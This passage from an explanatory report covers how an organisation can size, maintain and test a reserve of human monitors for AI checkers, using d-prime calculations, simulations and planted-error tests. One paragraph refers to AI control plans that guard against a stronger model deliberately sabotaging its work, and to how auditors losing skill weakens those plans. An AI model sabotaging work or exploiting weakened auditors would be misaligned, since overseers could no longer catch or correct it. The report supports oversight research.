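The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also measured how well people learned a new skill in about an hour, not whether they lost an old one. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which don't require people to think of questions.

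Larger experiments suggest that the design of the help matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised maths practice scores by 48 percent, but the students then scored 17 percent lower than others on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

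In some studies, AI made people better at working alone. In a randomised trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised empathetic responses, and those whose attempts were judged by an AI that also gave advice improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons who had practised stitching with AI guidance did better than a control group in later tests without it.

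In the helpful cases, people made an attempt themselves and the AI guided or corrected them, while in the harmful cases the AI often supplied the answer. This difference probably explains the results, but Fan cautions that the trials have not proven it, because they assigned people to different tools, not to different ways of thinking. More effort is also not always better. In another trial that Fan describes, students who got only questions to reflect on often failed to improve their work, while those who also got direct advice did more to improve it.

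These results count against the strongest form of Mitchell and colleagues' claim, since working with AI does not always weaken people. A monitor who judges each case before seeing the AI's verdict might learn from the comparison. But a monitor who spends the day approving an agent's finished work is much more like the programmers who had AI write all their code. Most of the experiments involved students or beginners and lasted hours or weeks. None followed experienced monitors for years, so the long-term effect on them is unknown.

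### When nobody trains the next monitors

Experienced monitors eventually retire, and their replacements usually learn by doing the routine checks that AI is best at taking over. Medical writers call the result "never-skilling", because trainees never form the ability in the first place. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* raises this concern as an opinion and doesn't measure how often it happens. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no such harm, but each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

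The evidence that junior jobs are disappearing is stronger than the evidence that skills are. Fan cites two studies that found that junior hiring fell at companies adopting AI. These declines don't show how much the remaining juniors learn, or whether companies have found other ways to teach them.

The reports from banking and fund management are mostly opinion on this point. The hedge fund trade body AIMA's warning about future portfolio managers is a forecast, and Berenberg's statement about AI describes a plan. Substantive Research counted the mid-tier analysts who left, but its count doesn't show whether anyone is training their successors. The UK Investment Research Review attributed the fall in the number of qualified researchers to payment rules, not AI, though the fall shows that a profession can shrink in this way.

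The delay makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose an office has ten senior monitors and five juniors at different stages of a five-year training program. Each year one senior leaves, and a junior who has finished training takes the vacant place. The office brings in AI and stops hiring juniors. For five years it still has ten seniors, because the existing juniors keep filling the vacancies. By the end of the seventh year it is down to eight, and it starts hiring one junior a year again. The first of them finishes training at the end of the twelfth year, when only four seniors are left. Hiring more juniors at once would speed up the recovery, but a shrinking group of seniors would have to train them while doing the checking that ten people used to do.

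## Working out how much human checking capacity to keep

An organisation that knows how well its monitors detect errors unaided, and how fast that ability fades, can work out the staff it must keep to reach the level of detection it needs. For times when the automated checker is unavailable, Gan and Gan convert a detection target into an amount of skill, then add a margin for the skill people will lose before new training takes effect. The number of people needed to read all the cases has to be calculated separately.

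### Choosing the error and the target

The calculation covers one kind of error at a time, because people can be good at spotting one kind and poor at spotting another. An insurer might start with inflated repair bills and do a separate calculation for forged identity documents.

It then chooses a detection rate to reach while the checker is down, and a false-alarm rate it can tolerate. Suppose 200 claims arrive each week and six contain inflated bills. With a 90 percent detection rate, monitors miss about three inflated bills every five weeks. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they wrongly flag about 10 of the 194 sound claims each week.

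The next step is to find out what evidence would remain without the checker. People without special training will notice some inflated bills, and a simple tool, such as a list of standard repair prices, might still work. Both reduce the skill that monitors need.

How well the monitors can fill in for the checker depends on the cause of the interruption. If the software supplier has a power cut, the monitors will see the same kinds of claims as before. But if the checker fails because a new type of car has changed repair costs, the bills will be unfamiliar to the monitors too, and a test on last year's claims will overestimate how many errors they catch.

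### The sensitivity index

A checker finds some claims more suspicious than others. Suppose this suspicion could be scored, and that the scores for sound claims and for claims with errors formed two bell curves of the same shape, with the curve for errors centred higher. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the checker can't tell claims with errors from sound ones.

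A monitor flags every claim above some level of suspicion. Lowering that level catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same. It can therefore be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Hit rate is another name for detection rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

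The ten monitors in the insurance office caught 60 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 2 percent of sound claims, which gives a d′ of 0.253 + 2.054 = 2.307. If they flagged claims more readily, so that they wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound ones, they would catch about 75 percent of errors with the same d′. A manager who looked only at the detection rate would think they had become more skilled.

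### Why d′² adds up

Suppose a monitor reads the claim while a separate tool compares the bill with standard prices. Each produces a suspicion score with a d′ of 1, and the random errors in the two scores are unrelated. Adding the scores doubles the gap between the average scores of sound and faulty claims, but increases the random variation only by a factor of √2, because the errors partly cancel out. The combined d′ is 2 ÷ √2 = √2, so its square is 2, the sum of the two original squares.

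The same rule holds for sources of different quality, provided that each score gets a weight in proportion to its own d′:

combined d′² = d′² of the first source + d′² of the second source.

This lets an organisation subtract the evidence it already has from the evidence it needs. In Gan and Gan's simulation, one organisation catches half of all errors without its checker and 91.1 percent when the checker is working, with 5 percent false alarms in both cases. The checker raises d′² from 2.71 to 8.96, so it contributes 6.25.

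The rule fails when the sources miss the same errors. It also assumes that each source reports how suspicious a claim looks. A tool that only passes or fails each claim discards some of its information, so it adds less.

### A worked example

Gan and Gan measure human skill as capability, which is people's d′² minus the d′² of untrained people. They set the untrained level at 0.25, which corresponds to catching about 13 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

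To catch 90 percent of errors at that false-alarm rate, the insurer needs

d′ = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926.

The square of 2.926 is 8.56. If the failed checker provides no information and no other tool is available, the monitors need a capability of 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31. The monitors in the insurance office have a d′² of 5.32 and therefore a capability of about 5.07, well short of what is needed.

The requirement is sensitive to both of the insurer's choices:

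| Detection target | Capability needed at 5% false alarms | Capability needed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Accepting 20 percent false alarms roughly halves the skill needed to reach a 90 percent target. An insurer might tolerate that many false alarms for two weeks but not for a year.

Skill also fades during the interruption. Suppose monitors lose 10 percent of their capability each period, counting departures as well as forgetting, and that training which starts when the checker fails has no effect until four periods later. If a period is three months, new training takes a year to help. The existing staff have to meet the target at the start of the interruption and for the next three periods, so

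starting capability = 8.31 ÷ 0.9³ = 11.4.

The table converts capability back into detection rates at 5 percent false alarms.

| Periods since the checker failed | Detection rate, starting at 8.31 | Detection rate, starting at 11.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 90.0% |

To guarantee a catch rate of 90 percent throughout, the monitors have to catch about 96 percent on the first day. A team that scored exactly 90 percent in a test would pass but fall below the target before help arrived.

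For a lag of *L* periods and a share *q* of capability that survives each period, the general formula is

starting capability = capability needed ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1).

With a lag of eight periods instead of four, the insurer would need 17.4, which means catching 99.5 percent of errors at the start. Few teams could do that, so an organisation whose monitors take years to train probably can't solve the problem by holding a larger reserve.

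People already in training reduce the requirement, but only if they finish in time. If trainees will add 2 units of capability two periods after the checker fails, starting capability has to be 9.23 instead of 11.4. If they arrive one period later, it has to be 10.26, because the existing staff must meet the target alone for longer. The requirement also falls if the interruption is short, or if checking by hand during the interruption restores people's skill.

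Gan and Gan chose the 10 percent loss and the four-period lag to make the arithmetic clear, and neither figure comes from a real workplace. The studies of doctors and pilots suggest that unaided skill can fade, but they don't provide a rate that an insurer could use.

### From skill to the number of people

A d′ of 2.926 describes how well someone has to judge each claim. It doesn't tell the insurer how many claims its staff can get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for that:

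cases to review × time per case ≤ reviewers' time available.

Reviewers need enough time to check each case properly. With less time, they become more lenient and less reliable.

Suppose a proper check takes 45 minutes, each flagged claim takes another hour to follow up, and a monitor can do 25 hours of careful checking a week. While the checker is down, people have to read all 200 claims.

| Each week | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
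|---|---|---|
| Capability needed at the outset, before the margin for fading | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| Hours spent reading 200 claims | 150 | 150 |
| Claims flagged, including 5.4 real errors | 15 | 44 |
| Total hours | 165 | 194 |
| Monitors needed | 7 | 8 |

Accepting more false alarms lets the insurer manage with less skilled people, but it needs one more of them.

Having two monitors read every claim has a similar effect. Two people who each caught 66 percent of errors could together catch 90 percent, still with 5 percent false alarms, if their evidence were independent and they pooled their suspicions. If the insurer instead flagged every claim that either monitor flagged, it would catch 89 percent of errors but raise false alarms on nearly 10 percent of sound claims. Double reading would take about 13 monitors, and shared blind spots would make it less effective.

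The insurer should also count each role separately. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine learning conference, where submissions rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32 percent, so submissions per area chair went from 11.6 to 14.1. An insurer with plenty of people to read claims could be delayed in the same way if one senior adjuster has to settle every disputed claim.

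### How much people review while the AI works

The calculation so far covers interruptions. Even when the AI is running normally, people may still have to review some of its work. How much they have to review depends on how well the AI detects its own mistakes.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and said how confident it was. The researchers then worked out how many of the least confident answers people would have to review for the whole arrangement to be right at least 76 percent of the time:

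reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy.

They used half the cases to choose a confidence cutoff for each system and the other half to test it. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached 76 percent.

The table compares two systems with almost the same accuracy. The accuracy of the accepted answers follows from the published figures.

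| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of answers that people review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Scale AI's *Introducing READY*, a summary from the company behind the study, treats the two as different skills. A buyer who compares only accuracy could therefore badly misjudge how many reviewers to keep.

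The exact review shares are less reliable than the general finding because some systems used only a few confidence levels, which left few possible cutoffs. As a result, both systems in the table were well above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could meet the target only by sending every answer to a person.

No clinician reviewed any answers in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, which may be optimistic because reviewers would get the cases the AI found hardest. When they assumed 80 percent instead, the average share of answers that needed review rose from 53 to 76 percent across all the systems and targets tested. Reviewing more answers can't raise reliability above the reviewers' own accuracy.

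If reviewers' skills faded and their accuracy fell from 90 to 75 percent, the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would therefore still meet the target, but the one with GPT-5.4 would not.

Even with Sonnet 5, about 11 percent of all answers were confident mistakes that would go through without review.

An organisation that staffs only for this routine review will be short of people when the AI fails. If the insurer's monitors normally read 30 percent of the 200 weekly claims, two people can do the work. During an interruption, those two could read about a third of the claims, so they would catch only about 30 percent of all errors, even if they caught 90 percent of those in the claims they read. The insurer needs either five more people with the same skill, who could do other jobs when the AI is working, or a plan for the claims that the two monitors don't have time to read.

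### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

When an organisation buys the best automated checker available and keeps its human monitors as a reserve, the better checker can itself reduce that reserve. This is Gan and Gan's central result, and it can happen even when managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of missed errors.

The simulation covers three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its expected costs, including the harm from errors it misses. The table shows where each ends up after its checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

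| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human capability | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

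Detection is 12.5 percentage points higher with the best checker than with the weakest one while both work, but 53.5 points lower when they first fail. These figures come from a simulation with invented settings and do not describe any real organisation.

This happens because extra evidence helps less the more an organisation already has. The next table uses the same model to show what an organisation gains by raising human capability from 2 to 3.

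| | Detection at capability 2 | Detection at capability 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker working | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Best checker working | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |
| No checker | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |

More skilled people catch noticeably more errors every day when they work with the weakest checker, but with the best one their extra skill makes almost no difference until the checker fails. Practice and training cost the same in both cases, so the organisation with the best checker buys less of them. It gives up practice first because, in the model, the first units of training are cheaper than practice.

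The size of the effect depends on several assumptions. People lose 15 percent of their capability each period. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time and provides no information while it is down. New training takes effect the next period, which is why the gap shrinks to about 6 points after ten periods. If training took longer, recovery would start later, although the organisation might prepare for that by keeping more skill.

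The direction of the effect depends on human skill adding information while the checker works, and on better evidence from the checker making extra skill less useful. In this model, the second condition always holds if the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent. Below that, human and automated evidence can reinforce each other when detection is low, because neither alone is enough to justify an alarm. Even then, the result holds if the checker and untrained people together would catch at least half of the errors. Outside the model, some tools may make expert judgement more valuable, for example by pointing to evidence that only an expert can interpret.

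Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, instead assume that preserved skill is useful to a firm only when the AI fails. In their model of a single firm, an AI checker that performs better while it is working gives the firm no reason to let workers' skills decline, but one that fails less often might, since the firm would need its human fallback less. But the effect could go the other way, because workers may learn most from a system that usually works and occasionally fails.

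An organisation can get some idea of which model fits by measuring what share of the AI's misses people catch. If they catch many, they add information every day and Gan and Gan's mechanism could apply. If they catch almost none, their main value is as a fallback.

Singh and colleagues also consider whose skill a firm would preserve. A single firm would keep its least skilled workers most involved, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. When workers can move to another employer, firms may concentrate on the most skilled, who value jobs that build their skills further. This might help a firm keep good people but leave its weakest monitors unprepared for an interruption.

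Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that motivating people to oversee AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI fails less often. A monitor who skims 500 sound claims will hand in the same results as one who reads them carefully, so a manager can't easily reward the careful one. An organisation could then pay for a reserve of monitors and still not get the checking it expects.

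Over a long simulated history that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. But during interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other. Whether the best checker is still the better choice depends on how much harm a concentrated run of errors would do.

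### Lowest expected cost or a minimum standard

One way to decide is to minimise expected cost by comparing what the reserve costs with the harm it should prevent. Suppose the insurer's checker is down for two weeks a year, during which 12 inflated bills arrive, and each one that gets through costs $5,000. Monitors kept in reserve would catch 90 percent of them, while untrained staff would catch 20 percent, so the reserve would stop 8.4 more bills and save $42,000 a year. If the reserve costs $100,000 a year and catches nothing extra the rest of the time, the insurer should do without it.

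The other way is to set a minimum standard, such as detecting at least 90 percent of errors during any interruption. As an interruption becomes less likely, it adds less to expected cost, but the minimum standard stays the same. If each error were a missed cancer instead of a $5,000 overpayment, many people would want a minimum standard even if interruptions were rare.

Gan and Gan calculated the loss that a 50 percent floor would impose on organisations that all start with a capability of 2.5. On their scale, missing every error for one period causes 6 units of harm.

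| Cost per period | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, if the organisation bears all the harm | 1.835 | 1.203 | 0.701 |
| Extra cost of the floor, if it bears all the harm | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| Extra cost of the floor, if it bears 30% of the harm | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

An organisation that bears all the harm would keep enough skill to meet the floor with either of the two weaker checkers, so the floor adds nothing to its costs. With the best checker, the floor raises the cost by 15 percent to 0.807, which is still well below the middle checker's 1.203. The floor would use up about a fifth of what the organisation saves by upgrading from the middle checker to the best one.

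In many workplaces, most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation. For example, a customer whose valid claim an insurer rejects may never get the money. In the simulation with the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails.

Making organisations liable for the full harm would correct that incentive but would not guarantee any particular detection rate. The simulated organisation that detects only 21.5 percent of errors when its checker fails already bears the full harm, so a regulator that wants a minimum detection rate has to require one.

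When nobody knows how often the checker will fail, a floor is easier to set than a level based on expected cost. An organisation that has used a system for two years may never have seen a serious interruption, so any probability it uses to calculate expected cost is partly a guess. Expected cost can also mislead if errors are more common during interruptions, for instance because a faulty software update both disables the checker and corrupts the claims. A floor limits the share of errors missed whenever they occur, including errors that someone times to coincide with an interruption. It doesn't limit the number missed, which still doubles if an interruption brings twice as many errors.

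Average availability is also a poor basis for the estimate. Two checkers can each be down 20 percent of the time, one for single periods at random and the other for about eight periods at a time. Gan and Gan calculated the benefit of a first unit of capability in both cases, using the middle checker. With random failures, the benefit was 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. With long interruptions, it was 1.98 while the checker worked and 4.38 once it was down. So when interruptions are long, an organisation that minimises expected cost has the least reason to train people while there is still time, and the most reason after the checker has failed.

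Minimising expected cost makes sense for errors that an organisation can find and correct later, such as small overpayments. A floor on human checking capacity is better where a short run of missed errors could do irreversible damage. The choice is hard when a floor would be very expensive, and the organisation should then first consider ways to protect itself without a large human reserve.

### When few or no people are needed

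A second automated checker can replace much of the human reserve. Suppose the insurer has a backup that catches 80 percent of inflated bills at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which gives it a capability (d′²) of 6.18. If the backup's evidence is independent of the monitors' evidence, and the monitors can see the suspicion score it gives each claim, they need a capability of only 2.13 instead of 8.31. They would catch 46 percent of errors alone but 90 percent with the backup. A backup that caught 90 percent alone would remove the need for skilled monitors, at least for this kind of error.

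The backup has to keep working when the main checker fails. Two checkers that run on the same cloud service or rely on the same list of repair prices could fail together.

It also helps if the backup examines evidence that the first system ignored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete tasks. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the attempt failed, but the agents usually did nothing with it. The researchers judged that an independent checker reading that evidence could have caught 74 percent of the failures. This figure is an estimate of potential, not a measured detection rate, because an AI did the analysis and nobody reran the tasks with such a checker.

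Delaying decisions often costs less than keeping a backup or a reserve. An insurer might pay small claims at once and hold large ones for two weeks until the checker returns. This works only if interruptions are usually shorter than the time people can wait. Delay is suitable for routine screening scans, which can wait a few days, but not for scans of suspected strokes.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When work exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important AI agents or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, so that people can review the unusual ones and those that are hard to undo. An organisation that sorts its work this way before an interruption may need a much smaller reserve of reviewers, because they have to check only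 the cases that can't wait.

Outside experts are another option, as long as they can start before the next important decision. The insurer should check who else is relying on them, because if most insurers use the same AI system and it fails, they will all call the same few firms on the same day.

The organisation can also suspend the service. A software company might stop changing its product until its checker is back. But it may have to fix a security flaw before then, so it needs at least a few people who can check an urgent change without the tool. Someone must also have the authority to stop the service and know that the checker has failed. If the checker keeps approving claims while missing most of the errors, nobody will think to use the backup or delay decisions.

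The case for keeping no human checkers in reserve is strongest when people catch almost none of what the AI misses, the work can safely stop, and someone would quickly notice a failure.

When AI produces far more than people could ever read, stopping it may be the only realistic fallback. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. If the monitors failed, spending just one minute on each transcript would take more than 30,000 people, each checking for 25 hours a week. However skilled its staff, a company in that position would have to pause its agents or have another automated checker ready.

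## Keeping that capacity in working order and testing it

Aviation and nuclear power have faced fading skills for decades, and their main answer is to require recent practice. An office that checks claims or code could require it too.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Under the American rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. To keep flying a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it within the previous 90 days.

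The minimum for reactor operators is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11 percent of a full-time job. But hours and landings measure how much people practise rather than how skilled they are, and people can practise the wrong thing. Three landings probably give pilots little practice at the mental work that pilots found hard in Casner and colleagues' simulator study. The annual test for reactor operators is therefore as important as their shifts.

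Encouraging practice without recording it doesn't work well either. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General audited the agency and found that it had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flying, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand.

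Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on a fixed number of hours.

For an insurer, practice on ordinary claims may not be enough. A monitor who does 25 hours of careful checking a week and spends 11 percent of that time working without the AI would practice on nearly four claims a week, at 45 minutes each. If 3 percent of claims contain an inflated repair bill, the monitor would see one about every nine weeks and spend most of the practice approving sound claims.

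Exercises with planted errors can supply the missing cases. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that medical trainees who practised specific skills on simulators outperformed those with traditional clinical training. Exercises may not reproduce the variety of real work, so the insurer should also use real claims. Monitors can record their own verdict on a claim before they see the AI's, then find out which was right. Without that feedback, they could repeat the same mistake for years.

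### Testing people and the AI separately

Testing whether monitors can detect errors unaided requires cases they have never seen and whose correct answers someone else has established. If real errors are too rare, the insurer can plant known ones in claims it has already verified. Software engineers have tested their tools with planted faults since the 1970s.

The test should match the failure it prepares for. It might, for instance, include bills for unfamiliar repairs. The insurer should also record how long each decision takes, because a correct answer may come too late to stop a payment. The monitors must not use another tool that would fail along with the AI.

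Each monitor judges one set of claims without the AI and a comparable set with it. Both sets include sound claims, so the insurer can count false alarms. The AI then judges the same claims alone. Monitors may do better on the second set just because they have warmed up, so the insurer can draw lots to decide who starts with the AI.

Gan and Gan compare the results using d′² because the scores for people and the AI should add together if their evidence is independent and people use the AI's evidence fully. The first three rows below follow from one of Gan and Gan's simulated organisations, and the last row is an invented test result.

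| Who checks | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | d′² |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 2.71 |
| AI alone | 80% | 6.25 |
| People with AI, if they combine the evidence fully | 91% | 8.96 |
| People with AI, as measured | 85% | 7.19 |

The 85 percent in the last row is better than either result alone, but the people added only 0.94 to the AI's score, about a third of the 2.71 they could have added. They may be deferring to the AI when they know better, or they may mostly catch what the AI already catches. A pass-or-fail tool would also cause a shortfall. Testing the monitors on the AI's misses, with and without its verdicts, would show how much of the shortfall comes from deference.

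Scoring the AI alone also helps to find failures nobody has reported. If its d′ falls on new cases from current work, the AI has less information for telling errors from correct decisions, perhaps because the claims have changed. The insurer can then call on its monitors before missed errors lead to complaints.

AI developers could test their own auditors this way. In some safety plans, a weaker, trusted model chooses which of a stronger model's outputs people audit, in case the stronger model deliberately sabotages its work. Gan and Gan point out that these plans assume auditors recognize every attack they examine. If the auditors lose skill, the plans become less safe even though the software and the audit budget stay the same. Researchers who evaluate these plans already create attacks, which they could give to the auditors as planted errors.

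### Planting errors in everyday work

Announced tests mostly measure skill, so the insurer also has to plant errors in ordinary claims to find out whether the monitors are paying attention. The monitors shouldn't know which claims these are, but the insurer can tell them that it plants errors, and why, so that they don't feel tricked.

Someone outside the team should keep the list of planted claims and remove those claims before they affect a payment or a customer's record. The errors should also be rare. A monitor who finds something wrong in every other claim will probably look harder than one who finds something once a month, so a test with many errors could overestimate how often monitors catch errors in everyday work.

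This makes the test slow. An insurer that plants five inflated bills a week among the claims its monitors read needs 20 weeks to collect 100 results, and the monitors' skill may change in the meantime. Announced tests are faster, so it makes sense to use them to measure skill and to use planted errors to measure attention.

Neither kind of test measures how well a team detects errors that nobody thought to plant. A team could catch every inflated bill in a test and still miss a new kind of fraud. The insurer can reduce this risk by basing some planted errors on problems that customers, outside auditors or other insurers found first, and by paying an outside team to periodically investigate a random sample of real claims.

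### How large a test has to be

Gan and Gan calculate that testing a team on 100 claims that contain errors and 100 sound ones gives a standard error of about 0.25 for d′, if the team catches half of all errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the test measured that team's d′ at its true value of 1.645, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.16 to 2.13. At the same false-alarm rate, those limits correspond to detection rates of 32 and 68 percent.

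Adding sound claims helps more than adding errors. The table uses the same formula for all four tests.

| Claims with errors | Sound claims | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.12 |

At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 100 sound claims produce only about five false alarms, so two or three more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. Sound claims are also easier to find than errors.

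The smallest test can distinguish this team from one that could catch 90 percent of errors, but it can't detect gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a team that stops all practice and training loses 15 percent of its capability in one period, which lowers its detection rate from 50 to about 45 percent. The insurer would need roughly 7,000 claims with errors and 7,000 sound ones in each of two tests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. After four such periods, the detection rate would be 34 percent, and about 600 claims of each kind per test would be enough.

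Even the smallest test, 200 claims at 45 minutes each, takes 150 hours, or six weeks of one monitor's careful checking. An insurer can divide the claims among its monitors, but it then learns the team's average and very little about any one person. Giving all the monitors the same 20 claims would take less time but be less informative, because the result would depend heavily on whether those 20 happened to be easy.

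Repeated tests can also show how fast skill fades and how much practice slows the decline, if the insurer compares each score with the person's previous score and records of practice. Those records have to show how much checking each person did unaided, because job titles and attendance at training courses are poor measures of practice. Regression to the mean can look like forgetting, so Gan and Gan split each test into two independent halves and use one half to remove the effect of luck in the other.

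### Cutting staff in a way that can be undone

A test before a staff cut measures what the monitors can do, but not what will happen after some of them leave. To find that out, the insurer can reduce staff a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare those teams with the ones it hasn't cut yet. Before the first stage, it should write down the main outcome it will measure, the largest loss it will accept, the number of planted errors it will use, and how it will respond to each possible result. Someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the cut should make the decision.

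If the insurer stops the cuts only when detection falls by a statistically significant amount, a weak test can let them continue despite a large loss. Suppose the insurer will accept a fall of at most 10 percentage points and plants 100 errors in the work of the reduced teams and 100 in the work of the waiting teams. The reduced teams catch 54 and the waiting teams 60. The fall of 6 points is not significant, so the cuts would continue, even though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points, twice the limit, to a rise of 8.

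A safer rule requires evidence that the loss is acceptable before the next stage begins. The insurer continues the cuts only if the whole interval lies above −10 points, and restores the monitors if the whole interval lies below −10. If the interval includes −10, the insurer tests further before making any more cuts. The table applies this rule with 400 planted errors in each group.

| Change in detection, compared with waiting teams | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
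|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −8 to +6 | Continue to the next stage |
| −6 points | −13 to +1 | Pause and test further |
| −20 points | −27 to −13 | Restore the monitors |

These intervals treat each planted error as a separate case. Results within a team tend to be alike, so the real intervals would be wider and the insurer would need to plant more errors or include more teams. The insurer should also set a deadline for the pause, after which it restores the monitors unless the evidence has improved. Otherwise a temporary cut could become permanent without passing the test.

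The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, because an overworked team could keep its detection rate up by flagging far more claims. If the supplier updates the AI during the trial, all the teams should get the new version on the same day.

None of this helps if the monitors have already left the company. New ones might take a year to train, so a rule requiring the insurer to restore them could take a year to carry out. For the first stages, the insurer can move monitors to other jobs instead of dismissing them, let them keep their access to the claims system, and give them a minimum amount of unaided checking. This saves less money at first, but the insurer can bring them back within days. If it can't afford this, it should make the first stage smaller.

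The same trial can show whether practice is worth paying for. Gan and Gan propose randomly assigning a training programme to some of the teams that have adopted an AI checker, independently of the order in which they adopt it. If unaided detection holds up only in the trained teams, the insurer has good reason to keep paying for the training. If it holds up in all the teams, the skill may fade slowly, and the insurer could save the money.

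### Warning signs between tests

Tests are occasional, but an organisation's daily records can show when checking has weakened. Each sign below can also have a harmless explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of failure.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors approve cases faster than they could read them | The cases have become simpler | Compare approval times with the length of each file, and plant errors in the kinds of case that get the fastest approvals |
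| Monitors override the AI less often | The AI makes fewer mistakes | Have an outside team check a random sample of approved cases |
| Customers, journalists or regulators find problems first | It has become easier to complain | Check whether monitors had already approved those cases |
| Monitors almost never disagree with one another | The cases are clear-cut | Have them judge some cases separately, without the AI |
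| Managers keep postponing practice or tests | There is a short-term rush of work | Count how many planned sessions took place over a year |
| Monitors report problems but nothing changes | The problems were minor | Follow several reports from start to finish |

The number of overrides is as easy to misread as the insurance office's count of reported errors. Suppose monitors used to override 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes each month and now override 10. They still catch about 60 percent if the AI now makes 17 mistakes, but only 20 percent if it still makes 50. The company needs the outside sample to know which is happening.

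The last sign in the table has more to do with power than skill. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. Even an excellent monitor is of little use if nobody acts on their findings. The insurer should therefore track some planted errors after a monitor flags them, to see whether someone would have stopped the payment.

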